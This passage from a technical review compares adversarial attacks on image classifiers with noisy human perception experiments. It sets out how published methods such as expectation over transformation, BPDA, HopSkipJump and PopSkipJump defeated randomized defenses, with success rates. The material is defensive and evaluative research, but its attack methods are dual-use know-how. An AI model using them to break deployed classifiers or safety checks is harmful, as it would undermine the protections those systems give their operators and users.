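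The limit applies to the worst case among smooth, bowl-shaped problems, and the proof uses a region that shrinks as T grows. If the objective is exactly quadratic and the region has a fixed size, the error from noisy scores can fall as d²/T. Nobody knows the shape of a person's decision variable over the space of images well enough to say which rate applies. The results are most useful for showing that small differences take many trials to resolve because of the noise, not because of a poor choice of method.

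### Far from the category boundary

The direction estimates above are for a starting image on the category boundary. If the image is far from the boundary and the observer almost always says "cat," most answers give no information about which changes help. The table shows how the number of trials needed grows with distance from the boundary, for perturbations that are small compared with the noise.

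| Distance from the boundary, in noise standard deviations | Frequency of the less common answer | Trials relative to the boundary | The same, without subtracting the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.9 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 44 | 8,100 |

At three standard deviations from the boundary, the observer gives the less common answer about once in 740 trials, and estimating a direction takes about 44 times as many trials as at the boundary. This figure assumes that the average answer is subtracted before each answer is multiplied by its perturbation. Otherwise, hundreds of routine "cat" answers each add a random perturbation to the sum, and the multiple rises to 8,100. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues don't subtract the average in their formula, but this makes no difference at the boundary.

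Lapses make images far from the boundary even less useful. Suppose the observer presses a random button on 2% of trials. At three standard deviations from the boundary, about seven of every eight "dog" answers will then be accidents, and the number of trials needed rises from 44 to about 360 times the number needed at the boundary. The same lapses raise the number needed at the boundary by only 4%.

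A searcher can avoid much of this by first moving the image toward the boundary, for instance by blending it with an image from the other category. The searcher can also ask observers which of two images looks more like a dog. For two images that differ by a tenth of a noise standard deviation, a significance test takes about 2,500 comparisons. Judging the images one at a time takes about 4,900 trials at the boundary and 215,000 at three standard deviations from it. In this model, the paired question works equally well at any distance from the boundary because the answer does not depend on the observer's criterion, though real observers may find it harder to compare two images that are both clearly cats.

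### When noise makes a search easier

Without internal noise, an observer gives the same answer to every image on one side of the boundary, so a searcher who shows two clear cats cannot tell which is closer to being seen as a dog. With noise, response rates change gradually instead of jumping at the boundary. If the observer answers "dog" to one image on 2% of trials and to the other on 6%, the second is closer to the boundary, even though the usual answer to both is "cat."

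Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this with noisy classifiers. If a classifier is deterministic, the starting image has to lie within about one perturbation's length of the boundary, because otherwise every query returns the same label. When the probabilities change gradually, the starting image can be farther away and queries will still be informative.

In the table's example, the starting image's distance from the boundary is ten times β, the typical effect of a perturbation. The example assumes constant noise only and again uses d = 100 and C = 0.5.

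| Internal noise, as a multiple of β | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically unlimited |
| 2 | 2,000,000 |
| 5 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 7,600 |
| 20 | 23,000 |

With no noise, the chance that a perturbation changes the answer is less than one in 10²². A little noise makes the search possible but extremely slow, and a lot of noise hides the effect of the perturbations. The search needs the fewest trials, about 5,400, when the noise is a little over 60% of the distance to the boundary. At that noise level, the observer gives the less common answer on about 6% of trials.

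An experimenter can produce a similar effect by adding external noise to the image or using larger perturbations. The advantage over internal noise is that the experimenter knows exactly what random change each trial contained and can include it in the calculation.

Noise helps only if the searcher has to stay far from the boundary. With a noise-free observer and one example from each category, the searcher would usually locate the boundary closely enough in ten bisection steps, and would need about 52 more trials to estimate a direction there.

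## Attacks that average gradients over a defense's randomness

The trial counts above assume that the searcher sees only answers. Attackers of neural networks often also have the gradient. When designers randomized their networks' responses to stop these attackers, the attackers could often defeat the defense by averaging the gradient over a modest number of random draws.

### Why designers added randomness

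An attacker who takes many gradient steps against a network produces an alteration that closely fits that network. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, expected resizing or shifting the altered image to spoil the fit. If the computer chose a new size and position at random each time, even an attacker who knew everything about the network could not prepare for them.

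Their defense resizes each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 background. This gives 12,528 versions of every image. The defended networks still recognized 97 to 99% of the unaltered test images. One strong attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, but the same network with the defense classified 96.9% of the altered images correctly. In a 2017 competition, its designers combined the defense with adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples) and came second among 107 teams.

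Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defense and prepared their images against one or a few fixed versions of it. The strongest of these attacks reduced one network's accuracy to 32.8%. The team did not try to defeat all 12,528 versions at once, which they called "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might never converge.

### Expectation over transformation

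The attacker can use a random sample of the versions instead of all of them, which is the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that a network misclassifies from many viewpoints. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used it against random defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

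Let t be a random transformation of the image x, and let L be the network's error on the transformed image. The attacker wants to raise the average error over all possible draws of t. The rate at which an average changes is the average of the individual rates of change, so

∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the original image and E is the average over t. The attacker cannot calculate the right-hand side exactly but can estimate it by drawing m transformations, computing the gradient through each one and averaging. With projected gradient descent, the update rule is

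new x = x + α × sign[(∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(tₘ(x))) / m]

The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each number in the image, and α is the step size. After each step, the attacker moves any number that has changed by more than the permitted amount back to the limit.

Suppose an attacker takes one step against the resizing defense using three draws. The attacker's program first draws a size of 310 pixels and a position 5 pixels from the left edge and 12 from the top. It runs the network on the resulting 331-by-331 image and computes how the error depends on each pixel. Because the program knows the size and position, it can trace these effects back to the pixels of the original image. If brightening one original pixel would raise the error at a rate of 3 in this draw, and the next two draws give rates of −1 and 1, the average is 1, so the program brightens that pixel by α. It averages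 the same three gradients to adjust each of the other 268,000 or so numbers in the image.

Averaging a few draws can be enough to find the gradient's sign, even if single draws often differ in sign. Suppose the gradient for one pixel follows a bell curve across draws, with a mean half its standard deviation. A single draw then gives the right sign 69% of the time, an average of 10 draws 94% of the time, and an average of 30 draws 99.7% of the time.

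### The defenses that fell in 2018

Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network, the defense and the probabilities of the different draws, but not which draw the defense will use on the final image. Under these conditions, EOT lowered the accuracy of the network with random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0%. The attack changed no pixel value by more than about 3% of the brightness range. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image on all 10 draws.

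They concluded that the earlier attack failed because its images fit the small set of fixed versions too closely. Drawing new versions at every step prevents this.

Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off some of the network's units at random on every run, also fell to 0% accuracy. Its designers had tested it only against attackers who take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged 10 gradients at each one. They also had to keep the gradients from exploding, because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero.

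A third group of defenses transformed the image in other ways, such as random cropping or quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The designers had said these defenses worked partly because the attacker could not access the random draws. EOT alone defeated cropping. Quilting has no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues ran it normally but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. They call this type of substitution backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Combined with EOT, BPDA reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these defenses to 0%.

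### One gradient per step

EOT multiplies the computation in each step by the number of draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether attackers had needed it. They repeated attacks on five defenses that other researchers had broken with EOT, using only one gradient per step.

| Defense | Steps × draws with EOT | Success with EOT | Steps with one draw each | Step size | Success with one draw |
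|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 100 times smaller | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | Same | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | Same | 100% |
| Keeping only the most active units | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | About 25 times smaller | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for altered images | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | Half | 96.1% |

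The attack on resizing and padding needed 200 gradients instead of 30,000. For the statistical test, the attacker still used 4,000 gradients in total but spread them over more steps.

One draw per step can be enough because the attack averages the draws over its steps. If a single draw gives the right sign for a pixel 69% of the time, then in 100 steps the pixel will move in the right direction about 69 times and in the wrong direction about 31 times, for a net gain of about 38 steps. Smaller steps keep any one draw from moving the image far. Stochastic approximation averages a person's single answers over many steps in the same way.

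EOT does help when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tested a defense that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range. They used a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, with 1,000 gradients in total. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of 10 draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

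Designers can add only so much randomness, because the network must still recognize ordinary images. They usually retrain it on randomly transformed images, which teaches it to give the same answer whichever transformation is applied. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance and argue that it removes the protection. If the transformation doesn't change the answer, the attacker is in effect facing the undefended network.

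They show this with a classifier whose input is a single number. The number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the undefended classifier uses the number's sign to choose the class. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary to compensate for this mean, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the effect of the randomness. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5, when the added number has a standard deviation of 1.

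| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Share of correct answers that survive | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random, not retrained | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Random, retrained | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Random, retrained, majority vote | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that remain correct after the attack. Randomness improves this share until the vote removes the randomness, but the random classifiers make more errors than the undefended one both before and after the attack. Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to errors that the randomness introduces.

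Experiments on real images showed the same trade-off. With up to six random transformations, retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90% but also raised the attacker's success rate to nearly 100%.

### Why BaRT lasted three years

The transformations in that experiment came from Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defense. It applies a random selection of transformations in random order and with random settings, for instance a swirl, then added noise, then a color change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes BaRT as a response to EOT, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. There are about 6.4 million ordered sequences of 5 different transformations chosen from 25, not counting their random settings.

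BaRT's designers tested it against EOT combined with BPDA, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), and reported accuracy under attack 24 times higher than that of earlier defenses. The defense held until 2022, when Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the test had used poor gradients.

Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so its designers trained small networks to imitate them and used the networks' gradients instead. Each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so they could not imitate a crop, which moves parts of the image much farther. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense, because the original code was not available, and tested it on a ten-class set of photographs. Accuracy was 88% without an attack and 52% when the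 attack used gradients from the imitations. Treating the transformations as if they did nothing lowered accuracy further, to 36%. Using exact gradients where they existed and imitations for the rest lowered it to 25%.

Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest version of the defense they could, using only transformations with exact gradients. Plain EOT left it with 71% accuracy. Their attack reduced this to 6% by making the gradients vary less from draw to draw and combining them better across steps. It averaged the network's scores for each class over the draws before computing the error, instead of averaging the errors. It gave more weight to parts of the gradient that tend to carry over between networks. It also used momentum, in which each step follows a running average of earlier gradients. Momentum alone reduced accuracy only to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced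 it to 51%.

Averaging was therefore necessary here but not enough, and the improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its success leveled off. On a set of smaller images, it improved much less on plain EOT, lowering accuracy from 34% to 30%. Adversarially trained networks without randomness did better than the random defense on both sets, keeping 37% and 47% accuracy.

AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, lowered accuracy on the photographs only from 89% to 85% when combined with EOT. AutoAttack usually stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. If the network is random, that mistake may be due to chance, and the network may classify the same image correctly the next time. A search for stimuli that mislead people can go wrong in the same way if it stops the first time someone answers "dog."

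### Purification with diffusion models

Many recent defenses use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, was published in 2022 and had a reported accuracy of 70.64% under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

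Attacking DiffPure requires computing a gradient through the whole chain of cleaning steps, which takes a lot of memory. Early evaluations used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, instead saved the image after every cleaning step and recomputed the steps one at a time while working backward. This roughly doubles the computing time but gives exact gradients with a fixed amount of memory. With 20 random draws per attack step, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%. Exact gradients also reduced the accuracy of a related defense, which cleans images with a different kind of model, to 6%. Its designers had reported 55%.

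Gradient quality again mattered more than averaging. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure using BPDA with the same 20 draws, its accuracy was 86%.

They also found that the random draws made the results unreliable. In three attacks on the same 60 images, accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58% when they classified each final image once, and 55%, 57% and 58% when they averaged over 50 runs per image. When they rechecked another team's attack with 50 runs, DiffPure's measured accuracy rose from the published 47% to 62%. Counting an attack as successful at the first error, as some evaluations do, can make it look stronger than it is.

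### Fresh randomness at test time

An EOT attacker optimizes an image against the average of many randomly drawn classifiers, but the defender draws a new one to classify the final image, no matter how many the attacker averaged. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) therefore describes EOT as a transfer attack, meaning one prepared on one system and used on another.

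To measure the difference, Liu and Wei used the same random draw during the attack and the test. Diffusion purification then kept 23.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With fresh draws, it kept 71.9% against an attacker who used one draw per step and 59.3% against EOT. Alterations optimized for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. The EOT alteration had a correlation of 0.17 with the best alteration for one particular draw.

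Liu and Wei consider the 23.7% to be the defense's genuine robustness and attribute the rest to the poor gradients that randomness causes. The figure is a reasonable measure of what the purification does without the randomness. It is less useful for predicting what an attacker could achieve, because a real attacker would have to know the draw in advance. If the defender keeps the draw secret, the attacker's best option is the alteration that works best on average, which EOT is an attempt to find.

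This secrecy partly explains the low correlation. Suppose the alterations for different draws share a common part and otherwise vary independently. If the correlation between them is 0.08, averaging over unlimited draws could raise the correlation with the best alteration for a new draw only to √0.08, or about 0.28. Better gradients can still strengthen the attack within that limit.

### How many draws current evaluations use

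Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tried to make averaging less effective. Their defense passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random. They trained the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which leaves less of a common direction to recover with EOT. The table shows the defended network's accuracy against attackers who average different numbers of draws.

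| Largest change to any number in the image, out of 255 | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, especially for larger changes. The paper's main comparison with other defenses used BPDA and EOT with only 5 draws, so it probably overstates DRIFT's robustness. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, an attacker could average the gradients through all four filters, which would remove the sampling error.

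Twenty draws per step is now common. Du and colleagues use 20, as does *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion defense. At that rate, a 100-step attack has to run the whole purification 2,000 times for each image. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes how quickly the computation grows. It left one competing defense out of its adaptive tests because that defense needs three diffusion passes per run.

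Some designers have gone back to defenses without randomness. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a deterministic purification method and reports an accuracy of 66%, averaged over attacks with three ways of limiting the change to the image. In one test, the attacker knew everything about the defense, including its random number generator, but used approximate gradients. Du and colleagues' results show how much exact gradients can change the outcome.

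### Gradient samples and human answers

Optimizing a stimulus against people also requires averaging over random variation. The direction estimates in the previous section approximate the same quantity as EOT, the gradient of the average response. But with a machine, the attacker gets a gradient for every pixel value and knows the random draw that produced it. Each human response gives at most one bit, and the experimenter cannot see or repeat the internal noise that affected it.

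To compare the two, suppose that the gradients for different draws have a correlation of ρ with each other. The average of m gradients then has a cosine with the true average gradient of about

√(mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 0.08, as it is for Liu and Wei's alterations, averaging four gradients is enough to reach a cosine of 0.5. At the noise level typical of threshold experiments, reaching the same cosine with a person's answers would take about 290,000 trials for an image with 150,000 numbers.

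The difference comes mostly from the number of dimensions. Each gradient covers all directions at once, so the number of gradients needed does not depend on the size of the image, but the number of human trials grows with it. Even a perfectly consistent observer would have to give about 79,000 answers, so most of the gap would remain.

An attacker who knows the draw can also run two versions of an image with that same draw, as Guesmi and Shafique did in their paired evaluations. If the randomness adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels when they are compared, and one pair of runs shows which version is better. A person's internal noise takes a new value on every trial, so it does not cancel, and Liu and Wei's test with a fixed draw has no human equivalent.

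Time also matters more when testing people than when attacking models. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, because it makes little sense to assume that attackers have limited computing power. With people, a tenfold increase can turn a day of testing into two weeks, and participants get tired and learn. Even a threefold or fourfold increase from internal noise, which an attacker with gradients could ignore, is therefore a real burden for an experimenter.

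Randomness can also hinder attacks on machines when the attacker has no gradients and few queries. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues report no evidence that random preprocessing protects a network from white-box attackers. But they accept that it adds noise to the attacker's search, which makes attacks harder in the black-box setting, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

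## Attacks that see only a noisy label

An attacker who sees only a network's chosen label gets about as much information as an experimenter who shows images to a person. Researchers have run such attacks on networks with unreliable labels, and the results are the closest evidence from machines on how much noise slows a search.

### The three steps of HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes a label-only attack that needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies, such as the original photograph with enough random noise blended in, and then repeats three steps.

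The first step bisects the line between the misclassified image and the original to find an image just on the wrong side of the category boundary.

In the second step, the attack estimates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly away from it. In the first round, it tries 100 small random changes, called probes, and combines them according to the labels they produce, as in the direction estimate described earlier. The number of probes grows with the square root of the round number, so the tenth round uses about 316. HopSkipJump also uses information from changes that fail, which the Boundary Attack discards.

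The third step moves the image in the estimated direction. If the network then classifies it correctly, the attack halves the move and tries again. The next bisection usually finds a boundary point closer to the original photograph.

After 1,000 queries on small color images, HopSkipJump's typical alteration was a fifth the size of the Boundary Attack's. HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match a strong white-box attack on these images, and 10,000 to 15,000 on larger photographs, even when any wrong label counted as a success. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, which would allow 10,000 queries in under six minutes. A person who makes 1,100 choices an hour would need about nine hours to answer the same number.

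### What one wrong label does

For a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, HopSkipJump's bisection takes about 15 halvings. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, 54% of bisections contain at least one error. Taking the majority of three answers at each point reduces this to 10%. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, 79% of bisections contain at least one error with single answers, and 35% do with majorities.

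The bisection has to be this precise because the probes are tiny. Each is about 1/784 as long as the distance to the original image, and most of that length runs along the boundary instead of across it. If a wrong answer leaves the image too far from the boundary, every probe lands on the same side and has the same true label, so any differences among the answers are noise. A wrong answer in the third step can also make the attack accept an image that the network classifies correctly, and the next bisection will then search a line that may not cross the boundary.

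Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how much label noise weakens attacks on 500 images of digits by replacing a share of the network's labels with other labels chosen at random. The table shows the median size of the alteration, adjusted for the number of pixels. Smaller alterations mean a more successful attack.

| Attack | No labels changed | 5% changed | 10% changed | Median queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
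| HopSkipJump | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 13,300 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 42,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.158 | 27,600 |
| Boundary Attack, majority of three | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 82,700 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 17,900 |

Changing 5% of the labels made HopSkipJump's alterations nearly four times as large. Taking the majority of three labels for each decision reversed most of that increase but tripled the number of queries. Voting did not help the Boundary Attack, which makes thousands of small decisions in a row. At this noise level, a majority of three is still wrong about 0.7% of the time, which could mean up to 200 wrong decisions in one attack.

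### An attack designed for noise

PopSkipJump, the attack in the last row, is Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' modification of HopSkipJump. It replaces the bisection with a Bayesian search, which assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. The curve has three unknowns: the position of the boundary, its steepness there, and a rate of random errors that is the same everywhere. After each answer, the search updates its estimates of all three and queries the point expected to be most informative about them. A wrong answer shifts the estimates, but later answers can correct them.

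The search also reveals how noisy the classifier is near the boundary. PopSkipJump uses this noise level to calculate how many probes it needs to estimate the normal as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. It stops searching the line when ten more queries there would reduce the number of probes needed by fewer than ten.

PopSkipJump's probes are much larger than HopSkipJump's. For a 32-by-32 color image, HopSkipJump's probes are about 1/3,000 as long as the distance to the original image, and PopSkipJump's are more than half as long. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first checked on noise-free networks that large probes worked about as well as small ones. PopSkipJump also skips HopSkipJump's check that each move ends on the wrong side of the boundary, because a reliable check would take many queries. Instead, it extends the next search line by half so that the line is more likely to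 cross the boundary.

PopSkipJump was tested against four kinds of randomness: drawing the label at random according to the network's scores, switching off some of the network's units, adding noise to the image, and cropping and resizing it. The attacker knew that labels could be noisy but saw no scores or gradients. In each case, the attack needed more queries because of the randomness, but its alterations were about as small as HopSkipJump's against the same network without randomness.

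At high noise levels, PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million queries for one image. HopSkipJump with majority voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to do equally well, even at low noise levels. Much of this difference came from HopSkipJump's tiny probes. With larger probes, voting needed far fewer queries, but still more than PopSkipJump.

### What the changes would mean with a person

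The Bayesian search would transfer most easily to human observers. Its curve is a psychometric function that allows for lapses, and psychologists already use Bayesian methods to choose the next stimulus when they measure thresholds. However, the search treats repeated answers as independent and the boundary as fixed, so its estimate of the boundary could be overconfident if the observer's criterion drifts.

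Large probes would matter even more with a person than with a network. Suppose the line between the two 32-by-32 images crosses the boundary at a right angle and spans ten standard deviations of the person's constant internal noise. A typical HopSkipJump probe would then shift the decision variable by 0.00006 standard deviations, and a PopSkipJump probe by 0.1. By the formula for a linear observer, this noise would multiply the number of trials by about 290 million with the small probes and by about 100 with the large ones. Even with large probes, the 100 queries that the first round needs without noise would become 10,000 trials, which would take the person nine hours to answer. Later rounds would take longer because the probes shrink as the image approaches the original.

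A million queries took a few minutes on a graphics processor but would take one person 38 days without sleep. However, over 99% of PopSkipJump's queries are typically probes, and the answer to one probe does not affect the choice of the next, so an experimenter could divide the probes among hundreds of people. The resulting direction would work for the group on average, and disagreements between participants would add noise.

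Random label changes also model most human inconsistency poorly. Like lapses, they are equally common for every image, whereas internal noise changes responses most often near the decision boundary. Drawing labels according to the network's scores matches human inconsistency more closely. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hope their method will help with attacks on humans, but say this will depend greatly on the noise level.

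### Defenses that make queries unreliable

A defense against query-based attacks can be useful even if all it does is make the search take too many queries to be practical. Several teams have reported defenses that do this, but mostly against attackers who see the network's scores, which contain much more information than a label.

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added random noise to the output scores to stop attacks that estimate a gradient by finite differences, as the Kiefer-Wolfowitz method does. These attacks divide the difference between two scores by the size of the change to the image, so a small change magnifies the noise. If a pixel moves by 0.0001 each way and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.001, the error in the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 7.

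In the main tests, the attacker knew about the noise and averaged 10, 50 or 100 samples, but averaging did not restore the attack's success. An attacker with access to gradients overcame the same defense by averaging a few samples. In another test on 100 photographs, noise with a variance of 0.01 lowered the success rate of a second score-based attack from 100% to 2%.

In the example above, averaging 100 samples would reduce the error in the slope only from 7 to 0.7, while making the pixel change 100 times larger would reduce it to 0.07. Khan and colleagues adapted the attack by adding averaging and doubling the number of steps, so their results do not show how well the defense would work against an attack that uses larger pixel changes.

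In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise inside the network. They show that the chance of misleading the attacker rises as the defender's noise grows relative to the attacker's probes. The table gives one defended network's accuracy under three score-based attacks, in which the attacker knew about the noise and averaged several scores for each image.

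| Attack | 1,000 queries, no averaging | 1,000 queries, averages of 5 | 1,000 queries, averages of 10 | 10,000 queries, averages of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 54.5% | 45.1% | 37.3% | 21.1% |
| SignHunter | 35.1% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| NES | 91.8% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

Averaging helped Square and SignHunter even when the total number of queries stayed the same, but it did not help NES. NES already combines many random probes into one gradient estimate, and the earlier calculation for human observers showed that new probes improve such an estimate more than repeated ones. Square makes a separate decision about each change, so it gains more from reliable scores. With 10,000 queries, no averaging and almost the same settings, accuracy was 53% under Square and 86% under NES, so averaging made Square much stronger and NES slightly weaker.

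Nguyen and colleagues also tested attacks that see only labels. Under one, SignFlip, the same type of network kept 21% accuracy without a defense and 83% with noise inside it. But SignFlip did not allow for the noise. Small amounts of noise also ruined HopSkipJump but made little difference to PopSkipJump, which does allow for it, so the 83% may be due more to SignFlip's handling of noise than to the network's robustness.

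Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, defended networks that process an image as a sequence of patches by randomly shuffling or dropping some of the patch information. They tested the defense against attacks including Square, which uses scores, and HopSkipJump, which uses labels, but the attackers did not know about the defense. Gu and colleagues argue that a better-informed attacker would also struggle, because averaging out the randomness takes many queries, which these attacks are designed to avoid. This argument is reasonable if each query costs money or risks detection, but it does not show that an attacker who can make more queries would fail.

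Newer defenses differ in how much their randomness helps. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all the network's raw scores by the same random number, which can be as high as 1,000. When attackers who knew about the defense averaged ten queries per image, their success rate rose only from 36% to 43%. Against a defense that adds noise to the image, the same averaging raised it from 57% to 83%. Large multipliers push the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the attacker learns little more from them than from the label. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that averaging enough queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

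Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, reject randomness because attackers can average it away. Their defense always alters an image's scores in the same way, chosen to point the attacker in a wrong direction. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, also distort scores by a fixed rule, so that an attacker's progress sometimes looks like a setback. They tested it against attackers who adapted by reversing direction or occasionally accepting worse scores. In the worst case, accuracy on one network was 66%, compared with 42% for an earlier fixed defense whose weakness these attacks exploited. A random version of their defense performed almost the same, but they describe it as easier to bypass.

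These three defenses leave the label unchanged, so they do not protect against an attack that uses only labels. They are also a poor guide to human noise, because that noise changes the answer.

Repeated queries may also reveal the attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests a label-only attack against Blacklight, a detector that flags suspiciously similar queries. The detector caught most competing attacks every time, but a version of the new attack with more varied queries evaded it. Participants in double-pass experiments often fail to notice repeated patterns of static, but they would probably recognize a repeated photograph more easily.

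### Submitting the same input again

Randomness can also help an attacker who does no searching. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider someone who submits the same input until the classifier makes a mistake, which requires seeing only the label. They call this the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

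If a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, independently each time, the chance of N correct answers in a row is p^N. When p is 98%, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 13%. A classifier without randomness that had the same 98% accuracy across a set of inputs would always fail on the same 2% of them, so an attacker would gain nothing by repeating an input.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of their labels. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. For comparison, they made a second version with a fixed random seed, so that every vote used the same noise. The random version became less accurate as the number of attempts grew, even with the 100 copies per vote that its designers had used,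 while the fixed version's accuracy stayed constant. The attacker had not altered the images, so the additional errors came entirely from the defense's randomness.

They then asked whether fixing the seed would make defenses easier to defeat with gradients. For randomized smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more copies. Fixing the seed also made almost no difference for a defense that adds noise to an image and then uses a model to move it toward more typical images. DiffPure, the diffusion defense, lost more, falling from 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the accuracy with fresh noise.

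Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the parts of these defenses that do not need randomness. The results for smoothing support this well. The DiffPure figures are harder to interpret because stronger attacks with exact gradients later reduced the random version's accuracy to 43%. Accuracy was also high with only two or three known patterns, which suggests that the attack was weak, because an attacker could have averaged the gradients over them.

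They advise against randomness in defenses against white-box attackers, but cite evidence that it helps against attackers who rely on queries. They also favor fixed defenses because researchers can check them more thoroughly, for instance by systematically searching the area around an image for errors.

### Chance errors and caused errors

The same calculation applies to people, whether one person sees a stimulus many times or many people see it once. The table shows the chance of at least one error if the answers are independent.

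| Chance of a correct answer each time | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Internal noise can work against people when a single mistake is enough to cause harm. A fraudster who sends the same message to 10,000 people can expect ten mistakes even if each person has a 99.9% chance of judging it correctly.

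The calculation requires the accuracy for the particular stimulus, not an average over many. Suppose people always judge half of a set of images correctly and judge the other half correctly 90% of the time. Their average accuracy of 95% would suggest that only 0.6% of the images would be judged correctly in 100 out of 100 showings, but about half would be, because nobody misjudges the easy ones. Memory could also make one person's answers less independent than assumed in the table.

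A single wrong answer does not show that a stimulus changed anyone's judgment. If lapses make people call an ordinary picture of a cat a dog on 2% of trials, 100 showings will produce at least one "dog" answer 87% of the time.

To tell whether an alteration caused errors, an experimenter has to compare the altered image with the original under the same conditions. If people call the original cat a dog 2% of the time and 5 out of 100 call the altered cat a dog, the alteration may have raised the error rate to 5%. But even if the rate were still 2%, five or more errors would occur about 5% of the time, so an experimenter who tried 20 useless alterations could expect one such result. Reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 580 answers to each version.

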